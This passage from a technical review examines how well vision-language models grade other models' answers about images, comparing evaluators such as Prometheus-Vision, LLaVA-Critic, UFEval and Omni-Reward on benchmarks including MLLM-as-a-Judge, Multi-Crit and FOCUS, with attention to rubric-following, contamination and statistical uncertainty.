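The choice of responses probably raised all the correlations. Fuyu-8B is much weaker than GPT-4V, so many of the differences in quality were large, and a grader could do fairly well just by recognizing which model wrote each response. Someone choosing between two versions of the same model needs a grader that can make much finer distinctions. Lee and colleagues don't report how closely the students agreed with one another, so it's unclear how much room for improvement there was.

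The students also compared the written feedback from Prometheus-Vision, GPT-4 and GPT-4V. They rated Prometheus-Vision's feedback as good as or better than GPT-4V's 57.78% of the time, and as good as or better than GPT-4's 45.93% of the time. Lee and colleagues describe these as results on 135 instances, but there were only 45 items. A group of three students judged each pairing, so the percentages correspond to 78 and 62 of 135 votes. Because votes on the same item aren't independent, the results are less certain than results from 135 separate comparisons would be.

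The percentages also include ties. Without them, GPT-4's feedback won 73 votes and Prometheus-Vision's won at most 62. Coming this close is still impressive for a 13-billion-parameter model. But the students chose the feedback they thought was better, which may not be the feedback that led to the right score.

### A larger test, with much lower correlations

MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, is more than a hundred times as large. They took 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including captions, math, charts and infographics, and collected about 17,000 responses from six VLMs. They divided the responses into groups for scoring, pairwise comparison and batch ranking. Six of the paper's authors graded the responses and were told to ignore length, position and the names of the models.

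Scoring uses one general 1-to-5 scale, with no question-specific rubric. The reported figure is the average of the correlations within the 14 datasets. The table shows results from *LLaVA-Critic* alongside a rough conversion to the probability that two sets of scores put a random pair of responses in the same order. If the scores are normally distributed with correlation r, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

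| Evaluator | Correlation with people | Pairs in the same order, estimated from the correlation | Accuracy when comparing pairs directly, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.158 | 55% | 57.6% |
| Prometheus-Vision 7B | 0.213 | 57% | Could not follow the prompt |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.314 | 60% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.393 | 63% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.439 | 64% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4V, run by the LLaVA-Critic team | 0.424 | 64% | 71.7% |
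| GPT-4V, as first published | 0.490 | 66% | 77.3% |

Training on the Perception Collection raised the correlation of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 0.158 to 0.213, which is a small gain for 150,000 examples. Chen and colleagues report 0.225 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with no evaluator training at all. On this test, then, a user could have gained about as much from a larger model as from Prometheus-Vision's training. (The two figures come from different teams' runs, so the tiny difference between them means nothing.)

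In the last two columns, comparing responses directly appears to work better than scoring them separately, but part of the gap exists because the direct comparisons leave out ties, which removes many of the closest pairs. The estimate from the correlation includes those pairs.

Prometheus-Vision's correlation with people fell from 0.674 on the 45 items to 0.213 on the larger test. GPT-4V also fell, from 0.771 to 0.490 or 0.424, so the larger test is harder in general. Averaging correlations within datasets also gives graders no credit for knowing that, say, responses to math questions are generally worse than captions. The tests used different sizes of Prometheus-Vision as well. The smaller study provided a reference answer and a rubric written for each item, which Prometheus-Vision was trained to use, while the larger test used a single general scale, which takes away the model's main advantage.

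Prometheus-Vision's accuracy on users' rubrics is probably higher than 0.213 but lower than 0.674.

Developers use GPT-4V as the standard to beat, so the difference between its two results matters. *LLaVA-Critic* used the benchmark's own code, but its correlation for GPT-4V was 0.066 lower than the published figure, and GPT-4V's pairwise accuracy with ties fell from 63.6% to 53.8%. A drop of almost ten points across thousands of pairs isn't sampling error. OpenAI may have changed the model, or the two teams may have used different settings. LLaVA-Critic-72B scored 57.8% on the same measure, which is above the newer GPT-4V result but well below the published one. *LLaVA-Critic* describes its model's agreement with people as comparable to that of GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which is fair for pairs if the newer result is right. For single scores, the model is still behind both.

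### What LLaVA-Critic learned from GPT-4o

LLaVA-Critic measured agreement with the teacher on 14,174 graded responses from 13 VLMs, and agreement with people on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Because the items differ, the numbers below should be compared within each column, not across the two.

| Evaluator | Correlation with GPT-4o | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained | 0.364 | 0.151 |
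| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 0.314 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B, untrained | 0.634 | 0.287 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 0.393 |

The two trained evaluators are nearly equal in the first column, but the larger one is clearly ahead in the second. The small evaluator's large advantage over the untrained 72-billion-parameter model also nearly disappears when people's scores are the standard. Agreement with people seems to depend more on how well the model understood images before it was trained as an evaluator.

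Agreement with GPT-4o also varied a lot by benchmark. For LLaVA-Critic-7B it ranged from 0.510 on LLaVA-Bench to 0.940 on LLaVA-Wilder.

For pairwise comparison, the team sampled 2,000 response pairs with human votes from WildVision Arena, a site where people compare two VLMs' responses. The prompts used the same templates as in training.

| Evaluator | Accuracy with ties | Accuracy without ties | Kendall's tau for the ranking of models |
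|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained | 53.1% | 64.0% | 0.715 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 59.6% | 72.2% | 0.763 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B, untrained | 59.4% | 70.8% | 0.763 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 60.5% | 73.6% | 0.779 |
| GPT-4V | 62.0% | 73.3% | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 73.4% | 0.819 |

These results are better than those for single scores. LLaVA-Critic-7B comes within about two points of GPT-4o. The differences among the bottom three rows are mostly too small to interpret, since the margin of error on 2,000 pairs is about two points. Training helped the small model more than the large one, with gains of 6.5 and 1.1 points when ties are included.

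The last column shows that evaluators agree with people more often when ranking models than when ranking individual responses. The untrained small model picked the human favorite in only 64% of pairs without ties, but its tau of 0.715 means that it ordered about 86% of pairs of models as people did. For GPT-4o, the figure was 91%. Errors on individual responses partly cancel out when an evaluator judges many of them, so a developer who only wants to know which of several VLMs is better can use an evaluator that is too unreliable to grade a single response.

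### Does a better evaluator produce better responses?

Another way to test an evaluator is to use its choices and see whether the results improve. The LLaVA-Critic team had a VLM answer each question five times and let LLaVA-Critic-7B pick the best answer. Compared with a random choice, this raised the score from 100.3 to 102.0 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and from 71.6 to 74.8 on LLaVA-Wilder. (Scores can exceed 100 because the benchmark compares each response with a reference answer.)

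Scores improved on both benchmarks, but GPT models do the grading on both, and LLaVA-Critic had trained on GPT-4o's grades under both benchmarks' prompts. It had therefore learned to do something close to picking the answers that a GPT model would score highly. The team didn't have people check the chosen answers, and didn't report how well the untrained model would have chosen.

LLaVA-Critic compared evaluators with and without evaluator training by using their preferences to train the VLM that writes the responses. It used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. LLaVA-OneVision-7B initially scored 90.7 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild. Training on LLaVA-Critic-7B's preferences raised its score to 100.3, but training on its own preferences, without evaluator training, raised it to 98.6. More than 80% of the gain thus didn't depend on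 evaluator training. On MMHal-Bench, which tests for hallucinations, the 7B model scored highest when trained with an older reward model based on human preferences, reaching 4.01 compared with 3.91 for LLaVA-Critic. A rise in a VLM's benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator used to train it agrees with people.

### Newer benchmarks and scores

Since 2025, most developers have reported pairwise accuracy on a few shared benchmarks. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) lists three main ones. Multimodal RewardBench 2, which Hu and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, is a harder successor to one of them. The margins of error in the table assume an accuracy of 75%.

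| Benchmark | Pairs available | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | ±2.4 points |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 4,711 | ±1.2 points |
| MM-RLHF benchmark | 170 | ±6.5 points |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | About 4,000 | ±1.3 points |
| Its reasoning pairs with text-only responses | 350 | ±4.5 points |

The MM-RLHF benchmark is so small that a lead of two or three points on it means little. It also has a stricter measure that gives credit only when the evaluator ranks every pair for a prompt correctly.

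Open evaluators have improved a great deal on VL-RewardBench. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists 73.0% accuracy for Skywork-VL-Reward, an open model with seven billion parameters. MM-RLHF-Reward, another open model of the same size, scored 50.2%, no better than guessing. Skywork-VL-Reward scored 79.8% on hallucinations, 65.8% on general instructions and 60.9% on reasoning. Hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark, so they count most towards the overall figure. Skywork-VL-Reward's unweighted average across the three domains is 68.8%, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o.

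Some of the progress may come from training on the test data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlap with RLAIF-V, a public preference dataset that developers use for training. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V were right 80% of the time, against 60% to 64% for models not trained on it. On the other 921 pairs, their lead disappeared. An advantage of 16 to 20 points on a quarter of the benchmark adds four or five points to the overall score, which is more than the gap between many competing evaluators. This makes scores on VL-RewardBench hard to compare without knowing what each model was trained on.

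Open and closed models now score similarly on Multimodal RewardBench 2, where MJ1 roughly tied with Gemini 3 Pro. But three of the benchmark's four tasks, with about 1,000 pairs each, test judgments about generated images. Only the 350 reasoning pairs with text-only responses closely resemble grading a written answer about a picture. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports results on those pairs separately. A model could score well overall and still grade such answers very poorly.

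*You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces a test that suits single-answer scoring better. It has 240 questions about images that users uploaded, divided equally among visual questions, safety and reasoning. Eight VLMs, from GPT-5 down to LLaVA-7B, answered each question, and people ranked all eight responses. An evaluator can score the responses separately, and researchers can then compare its ranking with the human one. Each question yields 28 pairs of responses, some far apart in quality and others close, so researchers can also measure how quickly the evaluator's accuracy falls as the differences shrink.

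None of these benchmarks involves people grading under a rubric that a user wrote. The 45 items from 2024 have wide margins of error, but they remain more directly relevant to that kind of grading than thousands of newer pairs.

### When the evaluator needs the image

In the 45-item study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as GPT-4V did, although it received only a caption from LLaVA-1.5. On the VisIT-Bench items, its agreement was slightly higher. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because understanding text matters as much as vision for charts and diagrams. I find that hard to reconcile with the setup, since a caption from a small VLM would preserve little of the text in a chart.

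 The reference answer is a likelier explanation, because it told GPT-4 what a good response should contain. With 15 items, chance is another.

Some researchers now deliberately withhold the image from the evaluator. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) test whether VLMs can infer things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show. One question is whether the letter T in a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. The benchmark has 522 such questions, each with a reference answer and one or more mandatory criteria written by people. The evaluator, Claude Opus 5, receives the question, reference answer, criteria and response, but not the image or video.

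An evaluator with the image might rely on its own reading of it instead of the reference answer. That would be a serious problem on this benchmark, where people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, but the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% and Claude Opus 5 itself answered only 30.5%. GPT-6 Astra answered that the T would hit the stop sign, but the reference answer is that it would miss. An evaluator that made the same mistake and relied on it would mark correct responses wrong. Without the image, the evaluator only has to decide whether the response answers "no".

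Guo and colleagues had models from three companies grade the same responses. Each pair of models agreed on more than 95% of the verdicts, with a kappa of at least 0.92. This shows that the criteria are clear enough for different models to apply consistently, but not that people would always reach the same verdicts, because the study didn't compare the models' verdicts with human grades.

Answering the questions still requires the image. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% when it had to answer without seeing the image. However, a grader with a good reference answer may not need it.

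This approach depends on the quality of the reference answers. Guo and colleagues put every question through three rounds of independent review and kept only 522 of 3,466. Few users have the resources to do that. If a model writes the reference answer and misreads the picture, as GPT-4V may have done with the telephone, an evaluator without the image cannot detect the error.

Like the grader in PerceptionRubrics, it also misses invented details that no criterion covers. Under the grading instructions for *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, an incorrect extra detail matters only if it contradicts a criterion. That is acceptable when the user only wants to know whether the model reached the right conclusion. But the evaluator needs to see the image when it grades a detailed description of a photograph, because any sentence might contain an invented detail.

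Developers can test how much their evaluator uses the image by having it grade the same responses with the right image and with one from another question, each with and without the reference answer. If swapping the image hardly changes agreement with people when the reference answer is present, the evaluator is mostly comparing texts. If agreement also collapses without the reference answer, the evaluator isn't ready for users who don't have one. Lee and colleagues included a reference answer in all their tests of Prometheus-Vision, so their results don't show how well it would grade from the image and rubric alone.

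## Whether the grade changes when the criterion changes

An evaluator can agree with people about which response is better overall and still ignore the user's rubric. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph of a man with an instruction to give a single ten-year age bracket and describe his hair. Response 1 puts him in his 30s, but adds that his hairstyle suits his "period attire", a detail the photograph doesn't support. Response 2 invents nothing, but its answer of "late 30s to early 40s" covers two brackets. People preferred Response 1 for completeness and Response 2 for factual accuracy.

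Suppose an evaluator chooses Response 1 under both criteria. It gets full marks on a benchmark whose only label for the pair is Response 1. Most of the newer benchmarks in the previous section have only one label per pair, so an evaluator could score well on them even if its verdicts never changed with the rubric.

The most direct test is to keep the response and reverse the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this for text, using 1,000 health conversations. A language model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged the same response under both versions. Its verdict changed for only 16.8% of cases with one chatbot's responses and 32.2% with another's.

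Even a perfect evaluator might not reach 100% on this test. If the criterion is "gives the correct dose" and its opposite is "gives an incorrect dose", a response that mentions no dose fails both. The judge was also weak in general. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and gave the judge one response written to meet it and another written to violate it, the judge told them apart in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of its failures therefore had little to do with the rubric.

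### Pairs on which the criteria disagree

Multi-Crit (November 2025, CVPR 2026) uses pairs of responses about images for which people prefer one response under one criterion and the other response under a different criterion, so it doesn't need reversed criteria.

Xiong and colleagues started with 3,538 pairs of responses from 11 VLMs. They removed most pairs whose responses differed greatly in length. For reasoning questions, they kept a pair only if both final answers were right or both were wrong, so that correctness alone couldn't decide the verdict. They also discarded pairs on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all preferred the same response. This left 707 pairs.

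Nine computer science PhD students then judged the pairs, one criterion at a time, with three students on each. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.718 on open-ended tasks such as captions and 0.805 on reasoning tasks. Xiong and colleagues kept a judgment only if all three students agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. They then prioritized pairs with conflicting preferences.

| | Open-ended | Reasoning |
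|---|---|---|
| Prompts, each with one pair of responses | 299 | 126 |
| Human judgments by criterion | 1,000 | 425 |
| Prompts with conflicting preferences | 206 | 109 |
| Conflicting pairs of criteria | 501 | 281 |

The criteria for open-ended tasks are completeness, visual grounding (whether the response refers to what is visible), factual accuracy, expressiveness, and clarity. Those for reasoning tasks are visual grounding, logic, factual accuracy, exploration of alternatives, and efficiency. Xiong and colleagues selected for conflicts between criteria and against easy pairs, so the results don't estimate how often an evaluator is right in ordinary use. But the labels are clear enough that human disagreement can't explain many of the errors.

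### Three measures

Accuracy on single criteria can hide the problem, so Xiong and colleagues added three measures.

- **Pluralistic accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the evaluator judges every criterion correctly.
- **Trade-off sensitivity** covers only prompts with a conflict, meaning two criteria on which people preferred different responses. It is the share of these prompts on which the evaluator also gives different verdicts for at least one conflicting pair of criteria.
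- **Conflict matching rate** is the share of all conflicting pairs of criteria on which the evaluator gets both verdicts right.

Suppose people prefer A, A and B on three criteria. The third criterion conflicts with each of the others, so there are two conflicts.

| | Verdicts | Criteria right | Detects a trade-off | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | A, A, B | | | |
| First evaluator | A, A, A | 2 of 3 | No | 0 of 2 |
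| Second evaluator | A, B, B | 2 of 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Third evaluator | B, B, A | 0 of 3 | Yes | 0 of 2 |

The first two evaluators have the same accuracy, but only the second changes its verdict with the criterion. It resolves the conflict between the first and third criteria but not the one between the second and third. None of the three evaluators meets the standard for pluralistic accuracy. Trade-off sensitivity isn't enough by itself, since the third evaluator counts as sensitive despite getting everything wrong.

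An evaluator that flips a coin for each of K criteria gets them all right with probability 1/2ᴷ and resolves a quarter of conflicts. It misses a trade-off only if all K flips match, so its trade-off sensitivity is 1 − 1/2ᴷ⁻¹, or 75% with three criteria. A high trade-off sensitivity can therefore mean either that the evaluator follows the criteria or that its verdicts are noisy. The conflict matching rate can distinguish these cases.

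The opposite baseline is an evaluator with excellent overall judgment that ignores the criterion. It resolves no conflicts, but it can still judge every criterion correctly on the 93 open-ended prompts that have no conflict, so its pluralistic accuracy could be as high as 31.1%. On the reasoning split, only 17 prompts have no conflict, so it could reach at most 13.5%.

### What evaluator training changed

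Xiong and colleagues tested 25 models, asking about one criterion at a time. In the table, the models trained for grading appear below the models they started from, followed by two stronger general models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Open-ended: all criteria right | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflicts resolved | Reasoning: all criteria right | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflicts resolved |
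|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.41 | 36.14 | 17.28 | 16.67 | 66.06 | 25.62 |
| R1-Reward | 17.73 | 45.63 | 20.36 | 19.05 | 62.39 | 24.56 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 18.39 | 39.32 | 17.96 | 16.67 | 49.54 | 16.37 |
| UnifiedReward | 18.06 | 16.50 | 8.38 | 11.90 | 22.02 | 13.17 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 11.46 | 37.86 | 12.77 | 9.52 | 51.38 | 17.08 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 11.70 | 43.20 | 14.17 | 13.49 | 50.46 | 22.42 |
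| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.43 | 64.08 | 33.73 | 37.30 | 75.23 | 47.69 |
| o4-mini | 32.78 | 64.56 | 43.11 | 53.17 | 83.49 | 65.84 |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest pluralistic accuracy on both splits. On open-ended tasks it scored 32.78%, barely above what an evaluator that ignored the criteria could achieve. But it resolved 43.11% of the conflicts, so it was clearly using the criteria. On reasoning tasks it beat both baselines by a large margin.

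All four trained evaluators resolved fewer than 25% of conflicts on both splits, which is worse than random guessing. An evaluator that gives the same verdict under two conflicting criteria must get one wrong, and a strong general preference makes it more likely to repeat its verdict.

UnifiedReward is the clearest case. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trained it on about 236,000 existing examples of how to grade images, videos and answers about them. Only 50,000 concerned answers about images, all from the LLaVA-Critic dataset. In Multi-Crit, the Qwen-based version had higher open-ended pluralistic accuracy than its base model (18.06% against 9.41%) but lower trade-off sensitivity (16.50% against 36.14%). It judged every criterion correctly on 54 prompts but gave different verdicts for conflicting criteria on only 34, so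 at least 20 of its 54 successes involved no conflict. Training seems to have made it better at choosing a generally good response but worse at judging by the criterion it is given.

(*Multi-Crit* once calls this model UnifiedReward-Think, the name of a separate version described in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, which reasons step by step. Both results tables list plain UnifiedReward.)

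R1-Reward did better, improving on all three measures on the open-ended split, although its share of resolved conflicts rose by only three points. On the reasoning split, it got every criterion right on three more prompts than its base model, but the other two measures fell slightly. LLaVA-Critic-7B's open-ended gain in pluralistic accuracy, from 11.46% to 11.70%, amounts to less than one prompt, and guessing would score about 10%.

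The trained evaluators improved most consistently on visual grounding.

| Evaluator | Open-ended grounding: base | After training | Reasoning grounding: base | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | 51.7% | 60.7% | 46.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 51.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| UnifiedReward | 51.7% | 52.2% | 46.9% | 64.2% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 48.8% | 47.3% | 40.7% | 43.2% |

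Xiong and colleagues conclude that this kind of training improves judgments about how well a response uses the image. That may be true, but a general preference for responses that mention more of the image would raise the same score. UnifiedReward's other reasoning results suggest such a preference. Its accuracy rose from 52.3% to 70.9% on logic but fell from 65.1% to 54.1% on efficiency, as one would expect if it favored fuller answers regardless of the criterion.

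Multi-Crit did not test Prometheus-Vision, and the trained evaluators it did test had learned mostly from overall preferences. Its results therefore don't show how well an evaluator trained on 15,000 rubrics, such as Prometheus-Vision, would do, though Prometheus-Vision's training data never paired the same response with two rubrics either. Multi-Crit also has only ten broad criteria, with no descriptions of score levels, so an evaluator could do well on all ten and still grade poorly against an unusual user-written rubric.

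### Reasoning first, and one criterion at a time

General training in reasoning helped small models more than training as an evaluator did. Qwen3-VL-8B comes in an ordinary version and a "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering. The ordinary version resolved 18.36% of open-ended conflicts and 19.22% of reasoning-task conflicts. The Thinking version resolved 37.33% and 51.25%, far more than any of the trained evaluators. At 32 billion parameters, the Thinking version was slightly worse on open-ended tasks and only somewhat better on reasoning.

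The type of reasoning training matters, though. Xiong and colleagues also tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with GRPO to solve problems such as math and chart questions. The training made them better at solving these problems but worse at resolving conflicts between criteria.

Asking about all the criteria in one prompt costs less but can make the verdicts less independent. With the photograph of the man, o4-mini judged both criteria correctly when it considered them separately, but missed the conflict when one prompt contained both. The table shows the share of conflicts that four proprietary models resolved with each method.

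| Model | Open-ended: separate prompts | One prompt | Reasoning: separate prompts | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.91% | 26.35% | 55.16% | 34.52% |
| GPT-5 | 38.52% | 43.51% | 56.58% | 61.57% |
| o4-mini | 43.11% | 40.12% | 65.84% | 55.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.92% | 41.12% | 52.33% | 40.21% |

The combined prompt included an instruction not to let one judgment influence another, but GPT-4o still lost about 20 points on each split. A model writes its verdicts in order, so the later ones can depend on the earlier ones. GPT-5 improved on both splits, so the loss isn't inevitable.

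Researchers have found the same problem in text evaluators. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines "rubric interference" as a change in the verdict on one criterion when the other criteria in the prompt change, even though the response is the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured a related effect in essay scoring, where scores for separate traits were more correlated than the essays explained. The leftover correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across 12 models. Differences this large are a reason to test an evaluator with both combined and separate prompts before choosing the cheaper option.

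Separate verdicts also leave the user to decide what to do when criteria conflict. A rubric that lists completeness and accuracy without weights doesn't determine which description of the man should win. Text evaluators often pick a winner anyway. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), models picked a winner the rubric didn't support in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, when they didn't reason first. Someone who needs a single winner should therefore set the weights in advance.

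### Training on many criteria

Two projects from 2025 included criteria in the training data. For *UFEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) collected 112 criteria from research on text, image questions, image generation and mixed text and images. Their dataset, FRABench, has 60,400 pairs of responses and 325,000 labels, or about five per pair, so an evaluator is trained on the same pair under several criteria. GPT-4o wrote most of the labels, including all those for image questions in the training set.

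Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct on 255,400 of the labels to make UFEval. They held back ten task types and 27 criteria for testing. The table shows accuracy on image questions only.

| Evaluator | Familiar criteria, GPT-4o labels | New criteria, GPT-4o labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before training | 65.9% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| UFEval | 90.4% | 86.3% | 80.9% |
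| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 52.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 82.4% | 81.5% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 85.8% | 84.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | | | 82.1% |

UFEval gained 17 points on new criteria and overtook a model ten times its size. Part of the gain must come from learning GPT-4o's preferences, because GPT-4o supplied both the training and test labels. The human labels avoid that problem, but Hong and colleagues list identical human-label results for familiar and new criteria for all six evaluators. At least one set is probably a copying error, so the 80.9% listed for UFEval can't be taken as its accuracy on new criteria.

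Accuracy on new criteria also doesn't prove that UFEval follows them. Hong and colleagues attribute its success to connections between criteria, such as engagement, naturalness and creativity. But if a response that is better on one criterion is usually better on the others, an evaluator with a single general preference will also do well on new criteria. LLaVA-Critic-7B, which had much less training on different criteria, came within six points of UFEval on the new ones, though its 52.2% on familiar criteria is hard to reconcile with its other results. The conflict matching rate, which could be calculated from FRABench's several labels per pair, would be better evidence of whether UFEval follows the criteria.

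More labels don't necessarily give the user more control. VL-MDR, the evaluator in *Learning What Matters*, learned from 321,000 pairs labeled with preferences on 21 fixed dimensions, such as object counting and privacy. Based on the instruction, it selects the three dimensions it rates most relevant and combines their scores using weights it also sets. A user could in principle change the weights by hand, but couldn't add a criterion outside the list. UnifiedReward-Flex, from *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026), similarly adapts its criteria to each input when it grades generated images and videos. Both models choose criteria to suit the input, which is a different skill from following criteria a user supplies.

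### Criteria in the user's own words

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to user-written rubrics. Its benchmark covers nine tasks, and 528 of its 3,725 pairs are responses to questions about images. People wrote the criteria freely, and three annotators judged each pair. One instruction is to write a two-stanza poem about a photograph of two cats. The criterion is whether the first stanza vividly describes the cats' appearance and position, so an evaluator has to disregard the second stanza, even if it is funny.

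Jin and colleagues trained on 248,000 response pairs labeled by general preference and 69,000 labeled by a specific criterion. For the second group, GPT-4o saw two responses and wrote a criterion that favored one of them, and three smaller models checked that the label fit the criterion. GPT-4o could choose either response, so the label could go against the usual preference. For example, if one response identifies a telephone correctly and another explains a wrong guess at length, a criterion about detail could favor the second, and an evaluator can't learn such labels from general quality alone.

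The main model, Omni-RewardModel-BT, writes no feedback. It gives each response a number r that depends on the criterion c, the input x and the response y. Training minimizes

L = −log [exp(r(c, x, y₊)) / (exp(r(c, x, y₊)) + exp(r(c, x, y₋)))]

Here y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ is the other. If their scores are 2 and 1, the model gives the right preference a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The same response can score 2 under one criterion and −1 under another.

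Jin and colleagues also trained a version without the 69,000 pairs, so their experiment is the most useful one on whether criteria in the training data matter. The table shows accuracy on image questions.

| Version | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, before training | 51.89% | 66.05% |
| Trained on general preferences only | 49.80% | 61.40% |
| Trained on general preferences and criteria | 60.23% | 72.79% |

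Training on general preferences made the model slightly worse at following written criteria, much as UnifiedReward became less sensitive to trade-offs. Adding the pairs with criteria raised accuracy by more than ten points on both measures. The size of the dataset alone is unlikely to explain this gain, because the full version had only 28% more examples and the first 248,000 had produced no improvement.

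Some details of the test make the result less impressive. When ties were included, Jin and colleagues set each scoring model's tie threshold to the value that gave its best result on the test. This favors the trained versions over the untrained model, though not one trained version over another. VLFeedback supplied material for both the training data and the benchmark, so the evaluator may have been trained on some of the benchmark's images and instructions, even though the criteria were new. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also reached 60.23% without evaluator training, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 63.83%.

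A second model, Omni-RewardModel-R1, explains its choice before giving it. Jin and colleagues trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 10,000 examples. Its accuracy on image questions rose from 53.03% to 56.06% with ties included, a gain of 16 pairs. Users who need written feedback therefore get a much smaller improvement than with the first model, although the two models also differ in their starting point and amount of data.

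Jin and colleagues also tested whether evaluators are less accurate when a criterion conflicts with their own preferences. They recorded which choices GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made with no criterion, then compared accuracy on pairs where the criterion called for the same choice and pairs where it called for a different one. Accuracy was lower in the second group by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude. A model that ignored the criterion would be right on every pair in the first group and wrong on every pair in the second. The gaps are much smaller than that, so both models use the criterion, but their own preferences still influence the verdict. The same test on Omni-RewardModel-BT would show whether training on criteria reduces that influence.

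These results all come from comparing two responses, but a rubric with score levels is for grading one. When models scored each response separately and the higher-scoring one was taken as their preference, accuracy across the benchmark's tasks fell from 71.60% to 53.30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 61.58% to 43.62% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Tied scores probably cause some of the drop, but an evaluator that can apply a criterion to a pair may not apply it well to a single response.

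Researchers could test whether an evaluator's grade changes with the criterion by having people and the evaluator score the same response under two rubrics. If people give it a 5 for accuracy and a 2 for brevity, the difference is 3. An evaluator that gives it a 4 both times is off by only one and two points, so its average error might look acceptable, but its difference is 0. Comparing these differences over many responses would show how far the grade moves when the rubric changes, even if the evaluator is consistently too harsh or too generous.

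## Errors and biases that affect the grades

An evaluator can follow the user's criterion and still give the wrong grade because it overlooks a mistake or rewards something irrelevant, such as length. One way to test whether it overlooks mistakes is to add an error to a good response and see whether the grade falls. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, April 2026) introduces FOCUS, a benchmark built for this purpose.

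FOCUS has more than 4,000 altered outputs in 40 categories, but over half are generated images. The rest are 1,726 written responses about images, 1,253 with a deliberate error and 473 with a harmless change. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, then rewrote the answers to add errors. In a response about cupcakes, "rainbow sprinkles" became "chocolate sprinkles". Other errors move an object, invent one, change a number or reverse cause and effect. People reviewed every change and rejected errors that were too obvious. They labeled a change harmless if it didn't deserve a lower score, as with a paraphrase.

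What counts as missing an error depends on the format:

- In single-answer scoring, the original and the altered response get the same score. If the evaluator scores several aspects, all the relevant scores have to stay the same.
- With a reference answer, the altered response gets full marks. The reference is the original response.
- In pairwise comparison, the evaluator fails to pick the original as the only winner. Khan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders.

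The table shows results on written responses for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. A good evaluator would miss few errors and ignore most harmless changes.

| Method | Gemini: errors missed | Gemini: harmless changes ignored | Qwen: errors missed | Qwen: harmless changes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring | 32.3% | 43.4% | 40.6% | 50.0% |
| Scoring with a general rubric | 36.6% | 42.0% | 40.8% | 45.7% |
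| Scoring named aspects | 27.8% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 42.5% |
| Scoring with a reference answer | 15.1% | 17.3% | 21.8% | 26.1% |
| Pairwise comparison (four prompts) | 11.6–13.3% | 12.0–16.0% | 13.6–14.7% | 13.7–14.9% |

Gemini missed about a third of the errors in plain scoring and about an eighth when comparing two responses. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each format defines a miss differently. In the reference test, for example, an evaluator that never gave full marks would be counted as missing nothing, even if it noticed no errors. The comparison test is also unusually easy, because the two responses differ in only a few words, which the evaluator can check against the image, while real responses differ throughout.

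Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote both the originals and the errors. Qwen wrote neither and did almost as well in comparison, so the advantage is probably small. Qwen is far larger than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter evaluators in earlier sections, and FOCUS didn't test any of those.

### Scores that change for no good reason

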